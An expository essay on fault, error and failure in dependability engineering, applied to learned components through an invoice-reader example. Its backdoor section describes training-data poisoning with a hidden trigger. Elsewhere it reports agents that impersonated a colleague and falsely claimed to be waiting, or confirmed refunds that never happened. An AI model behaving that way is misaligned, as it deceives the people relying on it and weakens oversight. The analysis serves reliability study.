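# Faults, errors and failures in machine-learning systems, and why wrong outputs often raise no execution error

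## The classical chain from fault to error to failure

Dependability engineering is the study of how computing systems break down and how to keep breakdowns from harming the people who rely on them. Its central idea is a causal chain. A fault, such as a mistake in a program, puts part of the system into a wrong state, which engineers call an error. If the error reaches the service that a user receives, the system has failed. Engineers developed this idea for circuits and hand-written programs, and it fits machine-learning systems less easily. A program that has learned its behavior from data can return a wrong answer in the correct format, on time, with no crash or error message. Deciding whether this is a new kind of failure or an old kind that has become more common requires exact definitions of fault, error and failure.

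The usual definitions of fault, error and failure come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Algirdas Avižienis, Jean-Claude Laprie, Brian Randell and Carl Landwehr, who hoped to record a "minimum consensus" among specialties. The work behind it began in 1980, when a technical committee of the IEEE Computer Society and a working group of the International Federation for Information Processing set up a joint committee on terminology. Some standards bodies define the words differently, but researchers still use the 2004 versions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three terms to analyze failed runs of AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps.

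### The parts of a system

In this vocabulary, a system is any entity that interacts with other entities, such as hardware, software, people or the physical world. Those other entities are its environment, and the system boundary separates the two. A system consists of components, each of which is itself a system, down to the level where an engineer can see no further structure or has no interest in it.

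For example, a company might use software with two components to pay its suppliers. A parser reads the text of each invoice and extracts the amount due, and a payment program receives that amount and sends the money. A user is another system that receives service, so the payment program is the parser's user, and the supplier is a user of the whole payment system.

A system's service is its behavior as its user perceives it. The service interface is the part of the system's boundary where the user receives that service. The system's external state is the part of its state that the user can perceive at the interface, and the rest is internal. The parser's external state is the amount it returns, while the variables it fills during parsing are internal.

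A system's function is what its designers intend it to do, and the functional specification describes that function. Service is correct when it implements the function. Avižienis and colleagues tie correctness to the function rather than to the specification because a specification can itself be wrong. A system can therefore fail either by departing from its specification or by following one that describes the function badly. They accept that, as a result, failures can be "subjective and disputable", and that people may recognize some of them only by the damage they cause.

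With these parts in place the three central definitions are short:

- A **failure** is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service.
- An **error** is the part of the system's total state that may lead to a later failure.
- A **fault** is the adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error.

The odd wording of the third definition is deliberate, because every cause has a cause of its own. If a programmer's mistake caused the error, one can ask why the programmer made the mistake, and so on without end. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell wrote in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, a 2001 forerunner of the taxonomy, that "Fault is a concept that serves to stop recursion". Where the inquiry stops depends on who is asking. If the invoice parser mishandles an amount, a developer will probably blame a line of code, a manager may blame a specification that never mentioned foreign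 invoices, and an accountant may blame the supplier's way of writing numbers. All three causes count as faults under the definition.

The 2004 taxonomy sorts faults by eight criteria, including whether a fault arose in development or in use, whether it is inside or outside the system, and whether anyone meant harm by it. It lists 31 of the 256 possible combinations as likely and puts them into three overlapping groups: development faults, physical faults in hardware, and interaction faults that come from outside during use. An external fault can usually harm a system only if the system already has a vulnerability, which is an internal fault that makes the harm possible.

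### How a fault becomes a failure

A fault can remain in a system for years without producing an error. It is dormant during that time and active when it produces one. An internal fault becomes active when some input or condition, called the activation pattern, exercises the faulty part. Most internal faults alternate between the dormant and active states.

Once an error exists, ordinary computation spreads it. A wrong value feeds a calculation, which yields a second wrong value, and so on inside the component. If one of these errors reaches the component's service interface, the component has failed. The larger system may still be in good order, since from its point of view the error is internal. But the next component now receives incorrect service, and for that component its supplier's failure is an external fault, which plants an error in it. In slides from 2004, Avižienis, Laprie and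 Randell, in *Dependability and its Threats*, put a name to each arrow of the resulting chain:

fault → (activation) → error → (propagation) → failure → (causation) → fault → …

One event can thus be a failure at one level and a fault at the next. The 2001 report gives the example of a short circuit inside a chip. The short circuit is a failure with respect to the circuit's function. It leaves a connection stuck at one value, which is a fault in the surrounding machine and stays dormant until some input uses that connection. Similarly, an error in a programmer's reasoning leads to a failure to write the correct instruction, which leaves a dormant fault in the software. The terms fault, error and failure therefore have definite meanings only once the system's boundary is specified.

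Many errors never become failures. The system may, by design or by luck, hold redundant information that corrects them. The incorrect part of the state may never be needed, or a later step may overwrite it. Wang and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that sends a malformed request to a tool and then recovers from the error. The taxonomy calls an error detected if an error message or signal indicates its presence, and latent if it is present but undetected.

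Faults also differ in how reliably engineers can reproduce their activation. With a solid fault, the same input produces the error again. An elusive fault is hard to reproduce because its activation depends on a rare combination of internal state and outside requests. According to Avižienis and colleagues, most faults that remain in large and complex software are elusive.

Whether a fault is elusive or solid determines which remedies work. A system can often get past an elusive fault by returning to a saved state and trying again, since the conditions that activated the fault are unlikely to recur. Retrying does not help with a solid fault, so the system needs a second implementation, designed separately by a different team so that the two are unlikely to share the mistake. Dionysius Lardner, writing about Charles Babbage's calculating engine in 1834, had already recommended that separate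 human computers repeat a calculation, and thought the check more decisive if they used different methods.

### Four viewpoints on a failure

The taxonomy describes any failure from four viewpoints. They are independent of each other, so a full description takes a value from each.

A failure's domain describes what is wrong with the service. In a content failure, the service delivers wrong information. In a timing failure, the information arrives too early or too late. When both are wrong, the service has either halted, so that the user sees no further activity, or become erratic, as when a broken device floods a network with meaningless messages.

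Detectability concerns whether the system warns its user of a failure. A failure is signaled if a mechanism inside the system detects the loss of service and sends a warning, and unsignaled otherwise. A failure can be unsignaled even when the underlying error was detected. For example, a program may write an error message to a log file that nobody opens and then deliver a wrong result to its user. Detecting mechanisms can also raise false alarms by signaling a loss of service that has not occurred.

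Consistency matters only when a system has two or more users. A failure is consistent if all users perceive the same incorrect service, and inconsistent, or "Byzantine", if they perceive different service, which may be correct for some of them. Finally, the consequences of failures range from minor, where the harm is about as large as the benefit of correct service, to catastrophic, where the harm is orders of magnitude larger than that benefit.

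Engineers use these viewpoints both to describe how a system failed and to choose how it should fail. A fail-halt system is one whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, only halts. A fail-safe system is one whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. It makes sense to prefer halts because a component that receives another's output can usually cope when that output stops, but wrong values are much harder to handle.

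Any such design relies on mechanisms that detect errors and recover from them, and the measure of how well a mechanism does this is its coverage. Coverage is a conditional probability:

*c* = P(the mechanism works | the error it is meant for has occurred)

If 10,000 errors arise in a year and coverage *c* is 0.99, the mechanism misses 100 of them. Raising *c* to 0.999 cuts the number to 10. Avižienis and colleagues attribute poor coverage either to development faults in the mechanism or to designers' wrong assumptions about which faults will occur. For example, designers may expect a component to fail by stopping when it actually fails by sending wrong values, or expect two components to fail independently when they fail together. A mechanism built on such assumptions can work exactly as designed and still miss most of the errors that occur. Engineers estimate coverage by mathematical modeling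 or by fault injection, in which they deliberately introduce faults or errors and observe the response.

Coverage takes no account of false alarms. A detector that raises an alarm on every output has a perfect detection coverage of 1 and is worthless, so one needs both figures to judge it. (Machine-learning papers also use "coverage" for the share of questions that a system chooses to answer, which is a different quantity.)

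### A parser meets a decimal comma

Suppose a programmer wrote the company's invoice parser by hand in Python, when every supplier wrote amounts with a decimal point. The parser turns text into numbers with Python's built-in `float`, which accepts a decimal point but not a comma. Much of the world uses a comma, and in 2003 the CGPM, the treaty conference that governs the metric system, declared that the decimal marker may be either one. The parser therefore has a fault, which stays dormant until someone sends an invoice with a decimal comma.

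Then an invoice arrives for 13,2 euros. Python raises an exception, which interrupts the program and passes control to any code written to handle the problem. The error message is "could not convert string to float: '13,2'", which also appears in the subject line of *ValueError* (Dagenais, 2014), a post to a mailing list for Python learners. Course material from the University of Vermont shows the same response to '1,000'.

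In the taxonomy's terms, the comma is the activation pattern. The error is a state in which the parser holds an invoice but has no amount for it, and the exception detects that error as soon as it arises. The parser then fails because it delivers no amount, but it signals the failure by passing the exception across the service interface in place of a number. If the payment program catches the exception and sends the invoice to a clerk, the supplier is paid on time and the company's system as a whole has not failed. If nothing catches the exception, the program stops with a message that contains the offending text. The fault is solid, so a programmer can reproduce the problem in a minute.

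The outcome would have been different in JavaScript. Its `parseFloat` function reads the longest valid number at the start of a text and ignores the rest, according to *parseFloat()* in MDN, the standard reference for web developers. Given '13,2', it returns 13. Given '1.249,50', which is how a German supplier might write 1,249.50 euros, it returns 1.249. Neither call raises an exception, so the payment program receives a value of the expected type and pays too little.

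| | Python's `float` on '13,2' | JavaScript's `parseFloat` on '13,2' |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Code that assumes a decimal point | The same |
| Error | No amount; detected at once | An amount of 13; latent |
| Domain of the parser's failure | Halt | Content |
| Detectability | Signaled | Unsignaled |
| Likely consequence | A delay, or some work for a clerk | An underpayment that the supplier may notice |

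Even the Python version could develop the same problem after a careless repair. A programmer might replace every comma with a point before the conversion, which fixes '13,2'. But the change also turns an American supplier's '1,000' into 1.0, an unsignaled failure where the old code would have raised an exception.

Hand-written code can therefore also return a wrong value without warning. If learned programs differ in this respect, the difference must be in how often this happens or how hard the missing check is to write. For the parser, the check is easy. According to MDN, a stricter JavaScript function, `Number`, returns a "not a number" value when a text has invalid characters at the end. A programmer can switch to it in a few seconds without knowing anything about the invoice.

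### Two meanings of "silent failure"

In the 2004 taxonomy, a silent failure is a special case of a halt in which the system delivers no service at all, such as when a computer in a network sends no messages. Engineers sometimes aim to build fail-silent systems, which stop delivering service when something is wrong with them.

Recent papers on AI use the same phrase for something close to the opposite. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, study agents that get information by sending requests to other programs over the web. In their example, an agent asks a catalog how many samples meet two conditions. The documentation gives one filter a slightly wrong name, so the catalog ignores that filter and counts every sample that meets the other condition. The reply is well formed and carries the status code for success,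 but the number is wrong. They contrast this with errors, timeouts and malformed data, which they consider easy to see. A catalog that sent no reply would be silent in the 2004 sense, but it would be one of their easy cases because a timeout would catch it.

Other papers define silent failure differently. *MAESTRO* (2026) uses "silent semantic failures" for responses that look plausible but are unusable. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses "silent failure" for agents that report success when the state of the system shows otherwise, such as an airline agent that confirms a $686 refund when the database has no record of it. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) applies the term to code that passes its tests but contains a security hole.

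*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), an eight-week study of one personal-assistant system, uses the broadest definition of silent failure. It includes any failure whose error signal never reaches a human in a form they can act on. This covers both a monitoring script that was dead for seven days, which is silence in the old sense, and cases in which a language model turned an error message into a confident and false report. Wu coins the term "fail-plausible" for the false reports and notes that their failure mode is plausible speech and not silence.

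The older vocabulary already covers nearly all of these cases. A plausible wrong output that nothing flags is an unsignaled content failure, and Wu's dead script is an unsignaled halt. The 2001 report lists "deceptive failure" among the symptoms of failure, though the name did not catch on. "Unsignaled content failure" is clumsier than "silent", but it distinguishes a server that responds with the wrong number from one that has stopped responding.

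### Learned components, the execution boundary and the semantic layer

The terms "learned component", "agent" and "harness" are not part of the 2004 taxonomy, but they help in applying it to machine learning. A learned component is a part of a system whose behavior comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules, such as a model that picks out the amount due on an invoice after training on thousands of labeled invoices. Learned components rarely work alone. Wang and colleagues describe an agent as a model plus a harness, which is the software that builds the model's context, calls tools, tracks state and schedules checks. The model is a learned component, while the harness is mostly conventional code with conventional faults.

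An execution boundary is a point where software can check a step without knowing what the task is. The exception in the Python parser arose at such a point. Other such checks use return codes, which indicate success or failure; types, which separate numbers from text; schemas, which list the fields a record must have; and timeouts. A system has many execution boundaries, most of them deep inside it, whereas its service interface is where the user interacts with it.

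The semantic layer concerns whether an output is true, relevant and what the user asked for. The value 13 passes every check at the execution boundary because it is a number in a numeric field, but it is wrong at the semantic layer because the supplier asked for 13.2. Wang and colleagues make the same point about an agent's memory, where a stored item can pass an integrity check and still be wrong.

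*PlanCompiler* (2026) describes a system that has a language model draw up a plan of data-processing steps, then checks the plan's structure before running any of it. The check can stop structurally broken plans, but a plan with a valid structure and the wrong meaning can pass. The failure then shows up only when someone compares the result with what the task required.

Software can perform some checks at the semantic layer. A programmer who knows that the lines of an invoice must add up to its total can write a program that checks this for every invoice. But the rule has to come from someone who knows what an invoice is, and medical records or legal briefs would need different rules.

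## Where the fault, the error and the failure lie in a learned component

Suppose the company retires its hand-written parser and trains a model to read invoices. Its developers gather 50,000 old invoices on which clerks have marked the amount due. Almost all the suppliers write a decimal point and use commas only to separate thousands, and only 50 of the invoices contain a decimal comma. The developers test the model on other invoices from the same suppliers, find that it is almost always right, and put it into service.

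Then a German supplier sends an invoice for 132,50 euros. The reader treats the comma as a thousands separator and returns 13250.00. The payment program accepts any positive number with two decimal places, so it pays the supplier a hundred times what the company owes.

The classical chain fits this case fairly well. The fault is the shortage of decimal commas in the training set, and the German invoice activates it. The error arises during processing, when the reader's intermediate values come to represent 13,250 euros. No check detects the error, so it is latent. The reader fails when it delivers the wrong amount, which is an unsignaled content failure. For the payment program, the wrong amount is an external fault. It causes a new error there, a payment order for 13,250 euros, and the company's payment system fails when the money leaves the bank.

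*On Dependability Concepts* (2004), a set of workshop slides, cautions that a component's failure is not necessarily a fault for the system around it. If the payment program had compared every amount with the purchase order, it would have held this one back. The missing comparison is therefore a vulnerability, and an investigator could reasonably blame the training set, the payment program or both.

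Nobody can point to a faulty line in the learned reader, as they could to the call to `float` in the hand-written parser. The reader's code contains nothing about commas, because its output depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts.

### Candidate faults and the errors they cause

*Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (Morovati, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2024) traces the root causes of faults to the program code, the framework that the code calls, and the training data. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) also lists deployment mistakes, network problems and attacks. The table below adds hardware and prompts, and shows where each kind of fault would first put the invoice reader into a wrong state. Activations are the temporary values that a neural network computes for each input. The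 context is the text available to a language model when it produces an answer.

| Candidate fault | Example in the invoice reader | Where the error first sits |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing training data | Too few decimal commas, or clerks who marked the wrong amount | Weights during training, then activations in use |
| A training objective that misstates the aim | A score for the share of characters that the reader gets right | The same |
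| Training code | A script that strips punctuation from the invoices | The training examples in memory, then the weights |
| Serving code | A program that decodes the invoice with the wrong character set | The text that reaches the model |
| Hardware | A particle that flips a bit in memory | A stored weight or an activation |
| Prompt | An instruction to give the amount "without punctuation" | The context |
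| Input | An invoice with a coffee stain over the comma | The context or the activations |

Reading clean invoices with decimal commas is part of the reader's function. The German invoice therefore activates a fault but is not one itself, so it does not belong in the last row.

Faults in the training objective take two forms. Sometimes a developer picks the wrong formula for the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. *Towards Understanding the Challenges of Bug Localization in Deep Learning Systems* (2024) gives the example of an object detector that learns very poorly because its loss is wrong. Morovati and colleagues reprint a real case from a programmers' forum, in which a model had to choose among several classes but the code used a loss meant for yes-or-no questions. The developer could report only "bad performance" and had not found the cause. In other cases the code correctly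 computes the loss the developers intended, but they chose the wrong thing to measure. If they score the invoice reader by the share of characters it gets right, a lost comma counts as one wrong character, however much money is at stake. In the older vocabulary, this is a specification fault.

The location of an error caused by a hardware fault determines how long the error lasts. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) models faults in computation as flipped bits in activations, and faults in memory as flipped bits in stored weights. A wrong activation belongs to one computation, while a wrong weight enters every later computation that uses it. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) relies on this persistence in its experiments, which flip two bits of a single weight and leave them flipped while an agent calls the model repeatedly. *PHOENIX* (2026) notes that undetected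 data corruption during training can also alter the resulting parameters. The computer that caused the corruption may then be working correctly, or no longer in use, when the model first gives a wrong answer.

An agent can be in error even when nothing is wrong with its weights or hardware. Wang and colleagues therefore separate the state of the model and its computing equipment from the state of the task, which includes goals, plans, evidence and memory. In one of their examples, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a repository. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The error was the agent's stored belief that Alex had received the question.

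### Are the trained weights a fault?

Every row of the table is debatable, but the weights are the hardest to classify. The reader was trained on too few decimal commas, so its weights produce wrong amounts. There is support in the literature for calling those weights a fault, an error or neither.

Like a fault, weights remain in the system between requests and do no harm until a certain input arrives. In the lecture slides *Reliable Computing I*, Tahoori (2016) says that a programmer leaves a dormant fault by failing to write the correct "instruction or data". Weights are data, and in a learned component they serve the same role as instructions in other components.

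On the other hand, an error is part of the system's state, which Avižienis and colleagues say includes stored information. On this reading, the training set contains the fault, and the weights are a latent error that spreads into the activations whenever someone sends a number with a decimal comma.

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, adapts the 2004 chain by making "insufficiencies" its middle term. Limits in the training data or the model's architecture cause insufficiencies in the trained model. Certain inputs, called triggering conditions, uncover an insufficiency and produce a wrong output. A safety failure can follow only if later processing does not compensate for that output. Burton separates insufficiencies from faults in the hardware and software that run the model. This follows the division between two standards for road vehicles, ISO 26262,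 which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as built but are not good enough for some situations.

The argument for a separate term is that nothing in the invoice reader has malfunctioned, since it computes exactly what its training led it to compute. There is also no document that states the correct output for every possible invoice. Burton holds that such a specification is infeasible for all but trivial uses of machine learning, so the requirements have to allow some wrong outputs. One wrong amount may then be within the limits the company accepted, and it would be odd to say that a component within those limits has a fault.

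*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) argues that fewer new concepts are needed. It accepts that learned components have their own kinds of fault, in the network's layout, the learning algorithm or the training set. But it argues that these faults can only make the component wrong more often, and that most ordinary software also fails by giving a wrong output for some input. It concludes that the existing methods of failure analysis apply.

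Some of this disagreement goes away once we specify which system we mean. Training is itself a system, and it delivers a model. Within that system, the thin training set is the fault, the weights being learned are in error, and the failure is the delivery of a reader that misreads commas. For the company's payment system, that failure is a fault in one of its components. Similarly, a short circuit in a chip is a failure of the circuit but a fault in the machine that contains it. How far back to trace the problem is then a practical matter. Developers who can retrain the reader will want to trace it to the data, whereas a company that bought the reader can do little except treat the whole reader as faulty.

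Another part of the disagreement is about words. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows a different standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which an error can be a human action and a fault is the manifestation of an error in software. Morovati and colleagues also place the error before the fault. In this usage, a clerk who marks the wrong amount makes an error, and the resulting weights contain the fault. Machine-learning researchers also use "error rate" to mean how often a model's outputs are wrong. In the 2004 vocabulary, those wrong outputs are failures, or candidates for failures.

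A flipped bit and the decimal comma case differ in more than terminology. When a particle flips a bit in a stored weight, a backup copy will show the correct value the weight had before. No such record exists for the decimal comma. The developers know which amount the reader should have returned, but they cannot say what any particular weight should have been, because many settings of the weights would read the invoice correctly.

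### Searching for the fault inside the model

Two experiments from late 2026 show how much this matters for repairing a model directly. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) created a fault with a single known cause. They copied a language model with 27 billion parameters and overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix in the copy with random noise, whose spread was 200 times that of the matrix's own values. The damaged copy could solve almost nothing. They then gave the intact model access to the copy and told it only that some values were corrupted.

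The model found the damaged matrix in the copy and wrote new values into it, without retraining. The copy's accuracy on mathematics problems that the model had not seen during the repair rose from 0% to 33%. On six sets of image questions, the copy regained 83% of the original accuracy. Smaller models from the same family could not repair copies of themselves. The new values differed from the original ones, which the model never read. So a useful repair did not require finding the correct value of each weight, even though one existed.

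*Mind the Gaps* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a fault that arose in ordinary training. Models that write code learn software libraries as they were at training time and keep using them the old way after the libraries change. For example, a model may pass a parameter that a newer release has removed. Repair methods usually look for the neurons most responsible for the wrong output and change them. Gu and colleagues asked whether those neurons are also the best ones to change.

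The two ways of ranking neurons mostly put different ones at the top. In three models with between one and nine billion parameters, the researchers compared the top of each list and found an overlap of only 0.15 to 0.20 on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of neurons on both lists by the number on either. Two lists of 100 neurons with that overlap share roughly 26 to 33. The list of responsible neurons also changed after one round of patching, with an overlap of 0.83 to 0.90 between the old list and the new one.

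Repair is still possible. The method that Gu and colleagues built on these findings raised the share of programs that passed their tests from 20.1% to 66.7% on average. But programmers look for the line that causes a failure in a hand-written program because it is very often the line to change, whereas the part of these models that causes a failure is not reliably the part to change. It seems fair to call the weights as a whole a fault in the deployed system, but a ranking of neurons by responsibility is not enough to show that the fault is in certain neurons.

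### Backdoors and adversarial inputs

A backdoor is the easiest special case to classify. Suppose an attacker slips a few hundred invoices into the training set, each with a small blue star in the corner and an inflated amount as its label. The trained invoice reader works normally except on invoices with a blue star, for which it outputs inflated amounts. This fits the class that Avižienis and colleagues call malicious logic, which includes Trojan horses, logic bombs and trapdoors that someone builds into a system during development to cause harm later. The backdoor is a dormant malicious fault, and the star is its activation pattern. The fault is also solid, because anyone who knows about the star can reproduce the failure at will. A tester who doesn't know about the star will probably never trigger the fault, and won't find it by reading the code.

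An adversarial input here is an invoice that an attacker designs so that the finished model will misread it, for instance by altering the image in ways a clerk would not notice. The attacker does not interfere with the training. Yu and colleagues distinguish white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's internals, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker sees only its inputs and outputs. In both cases, the crafted invoice is an external fault, and it can do harm only because the model is sensitive to such changes. That sensitivity is the vulnerability, and unlike a backdoor, it was not put there on purpose.

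In conventional software, the vulnerability behind an attack is typically a specific flaw, such as a program that does not check how much data it copies into memory. A programmer can add the check. A learned model's sensitivity cannot be traced to a specific flaw in this way, so another comparison in the 2004 taxonomy fits it better. Avižienis and colleagues liken an intrusion to physical interference that gets through because a device lacks shielding. The usual remedy is more shielding, and engineers argue about how much is enough.

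### When the surroundings change

Distribution shift occurs when a model receives a different mix of inputs in use than it did in training. *A Survey of Algorithm Debt in Machine and Deep Learning Systems* (2026) gives the example of a model that was trained on city scenes and fails in the countryside. *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks* (2019) defines a model's dependability as the probability that it succeeds under stated operating conditions, which may differ from those of its training.

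A small calculation shows what this does to the invoice reader. Say it gets 99.5% of decimal-point invoices right and 40% of decimal-comma invoices. While commas make up 0.1% of the invoices, its chance of success is

0.999 × 0.995 + 0.001 × 0.40 ≈ 0.994

If the company expands into Germany and the share of commas rises to 30%, the chance becomes

0.70 × 0.995 + 0.30 × 0.40 ≈ 0.817

The failure rate has risen from about 0.6% to about 18% without any change to the weights. In the older vocabulary, the use environment has changed. Avižienis and colleagues allow for omission faults in the description of that environment, so one candidate fault is a specification that left out German suppliers. Another is the decision to keep using the old reader after the expansion, since Yu and colleagues list outdated models among deployment faults.

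Yu and colleagues also separate data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the right answer to a given input changes. The expansion into Germany is data drift. The code models with outdated libraries are closer to concept drift, because the correct answer to the same request has changed since last year. Calling their weights faulty from the start is particularly awkward, because they were right when training ended and became wrong when someone else published a new release.

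### Random sampling and elusive faults

Many language models choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can yield a correct amount on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. This resembles an elusive fault, except that the variation comes from random numbers a program draws on purpose, rather than from a rare combination of conditions such as heavy load at a bad moment. An engineer who records the seed, the starting point for the random numbers, can often replay the failure. Fan and colleagues used the same seeds when they tested a model on the same problems before and after an edit.

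Retrying is the standard remedy for elusive faults, but whether it works for a sampled model depends on the input. If attempts at an invoice are independent and each goes wrong with probability *p*, then three attempts all go wrong with probability *p*³. For a *p* of 0.05, that is about 1 in 8,000. For a *p* of 0.95, which is closer to the reader's trouble with commas, it is 86%, so retrying helps little more than it would against a solid fault. In both cases, a retry happens only if something detects the wrong amount.

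Retrying carries another risk when a model writes the requests. A conventional payment program attaches a key to each request so that the bank can discard duplicates. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent's model writes the request again for each retry, so a key made from the first version may not match the second. The bank could then treat the retry as a new payment.

A model that does no sampling can still look random from outside, because nobody knows which input will come next. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) uses this to fit a learned sign detector into a conventional safety analysis. It treats wrong responses to randomly drawn images as random failures with a constant probability, and combines the responses to several images by voting. The worst case it considers is a detector that is consistently wrong. Voting would then give the same wrong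 answer, just as three readings of the German invoice would all give 13,250 euros.

### Blame among several components

Most systems have several parts, learned or not, that adapt to one another, so improving one part can make the whole system fail. Suppose the accounts department notices that the reader inflates the German supplier's amounts a hundredfold, and adds a rule that divides them by 100. Payments are now correct. A year later the developers retrain the reader on many amounts with decimal commas, and it correctly returns 132.50. The rule still divides this by 100, so the supplier receives little more than one euro.

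Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, documented the same effect in an image-captioning system with three learned parts. A visual detector listed words for what it found in the image. A language model, which had no access to the image, turned those words into 500 captions. A reranker then chose the caption that best fitted the image.

In one case the final caption mentioned a blender that was not in the picture. The detector had proposed the word "blender" with a score of only 0.57, the language model had generated an unlikely sentence containing it, and the reranker had picked that sentence despite the low score. Each component was somewhat wrong, so the failure can't be attributed to just one of them. In another case the detector had listed a computer that was not there. When people corrected the list, the caption got worse. The picture showed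 a teddy bear with glasses, and the language model gave that such a low probability that it generated a caption about a person instead.

Nushi and colleagues could not tell by inspection alone which part of the system to improve, so they paid crowd workers to correct each part's output by hand for 1,000 images. They then fed the corrected output back into the system and asked others to judge the final captions. The corrections cost $1,850 in total.

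| Corrected part | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had wrongly expected the detector to matter most. Correcting the three components separately produced gains that add up to 27.5 percentage points, while correcting them all together gained 29.1. The small difference cannot be attributed to any single component. Even the reranker's larger gain was limited, because only 80.8% of the images had a satisfactory caption among the ten it could choose from.

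The designers had trained the three parts separately, and workers could read what passed between them. The method of Nushi and colleagues requires intermediate outputs that people can interpret, so it does not carry over directly to systems whose parts are trained together. Those parts may exchange long lists of numbers that a crowd worker cannot understand or correct.

Recent papers attribute errors in different ways. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026), which concerns self-driving vehicles, calls an error primary if it comes from a module's own performance and propagated if a bad input from an earlier module triggered it. This scheme works well when a noisy camera image leads to a missed object and then to a wrong position for the vehicle, but it does not fit the blender, where every part received a flawed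 input and made it worse. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) organizes its 23 failure modes, drawn from 150 production incidents, by the boundaries where components interact. That would suit the accounts department's rule, which was correct until a new reader replaced the old one.

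## When a wrong output counts as a failure

Suppose the company adds a second learned component, a classifier that decides which invoices the payment program may pay at once and which must go to a clerk first. The company accepts it because it decides correctly 95% of the time in tests. In its first month, it misclassifies 50 of 1,000 invoices. It has failed 50 times if every wrong decision counts as a failure, but not at all if failure means falling below the accuracy the company accepted.

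Avižienis and colleagues have a term for each reading. A "service failure" is what they usually just call a failure. A "dependability failure" occurs when a system's service failures are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. The classifier's function is to sort invoices correctly, so each of the 50 wrong decisions is a service failure. The company agreed to accept that many, so there has been no dependability failure. If the classifier gets 80 of the next 1,000 invoices wrong, there will be 80 service failures and one dependability failure.

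A wrong output is still incorrect when it is tolerated. If the classifier releases a bad invoice, the payment program pays it whether the month's total is 50 or 80, and anyone tracing that payment needs a term for that single wrong output. A manager deciding whether to withdraw the classifier needs to know the rate of wrong outputs.

### What an accuracy figure leaves open

The company needs to say whether its limit applies to the monthly count of errors or to the underlying error rate, and over what period. If the classifier's true error rate is exactly 5% and its mistakes are independent, the count will exceed 50 by chance in nearly half of all months with 1,000 invoices, and will reach 55 or more in about one month in four. A count of 80 or more should occur less than once in 20,000 months, so it is good evidence that something has changed.

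Accuracy also gives every wrong decision the same weight. Holding back a good invoice takes a clerk a few minutes to correct, while releasing a bad one can cost thousands of euros. Avižienis and colleagues rank failures by severity and note that each level generally has its own maximum acceptable probability. Suppose the company accepts one wrong release per 1,000 invoices, and five of the 50 mistakes in the first month are wrong releases. That month then contains a dependability failure even though the classifier was right 95% of the time. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) treats acceptable failure as a requirements issue. It describes failure as inherent in learned systems, so developers have to find out which failures the people affected can tolerate.

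A requirement that a system make no wrong decisions may itself be a fault. Avižienis and colleagues count an unjustifiably strict requirement as a fault in the specification, because it raises development costs and can cause a project to fail. They cite the AAS, a planned replacement for air traffic control systems in the United States, whose first specification allowed three seconds of complete outage a year. A new contract in 1994 allowed five minutes, a hundred times as long. Development of the AAS failed completely, wasting $1.5 billion.

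Strictly, a service failure is a transition from correct to incorrect service, and the period of incorrect service that follows is an outage. Ten wrong decisions in a row would therefore count as one failure with a long outage, and ten scattered ones as ten failures. Almost nobody counts a classifier's mistakes this way, but their pattern can matter to the person or system that receives them. *The AADL Error Library* (Procter and Feiler, 2018) describes a catalogue of errors for a language that engineers use to model safety-critical systems. The catalogue has separate classes for errors in single messages, in sequences of limited length and in a whole service, because a component may cope with one wrong message but not with a long run of them. Similarly, a clerk may be able to reverse one bad payment a day but not a long run of them.

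Some safety engineers distrust all failure rates for software. According to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, hardware parts break at random, at a rate engineers can measure, but software failures are systematic. Each has a definite cause that only a design change can remove, and a failure rate can hide that cause. For example, all 50 of the classifier's mistakes might involve one supplier's invoices, so its accuracy on those invoices could be far below the overall 95%.

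The rate is still useful, but it applies only to a particular mix of invoices. The same work therefore recommends that developers of AI systems write down an operational design domain, a description of the conditions they designed the system for. The company's acceptance would then read "95% on invoices from our current suppliers", and it would no longer apply once the company expanded into Germany.

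### Limits and insufficiencies in the standards

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* uses a different definition of failure, taken from the 2017 edition of ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, a vocabulary standard for systems and software engineering. Under this definition, a system fails when it can no longer perform a required function or cannot perform it "within specified limits".

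If the specified limit is 5%, the classifier has no failure in its first month and one in its second. Procter and Feiler use definitions derived from an earlier edition of the same vocabulary, in which an error is a difference between a computed value and the correct one. Each wrong decision is then an error, so the first month has 50 errors and no failure.

This usage suits contracts, because the buyer and the seller can both see from the monthly count whether the product has failed. It is less helpful to someone tracing a single bad payment, since the classifier that released it may still be within its limits. If nobody specified any limits, no number of wrong outputs counts as a failure.

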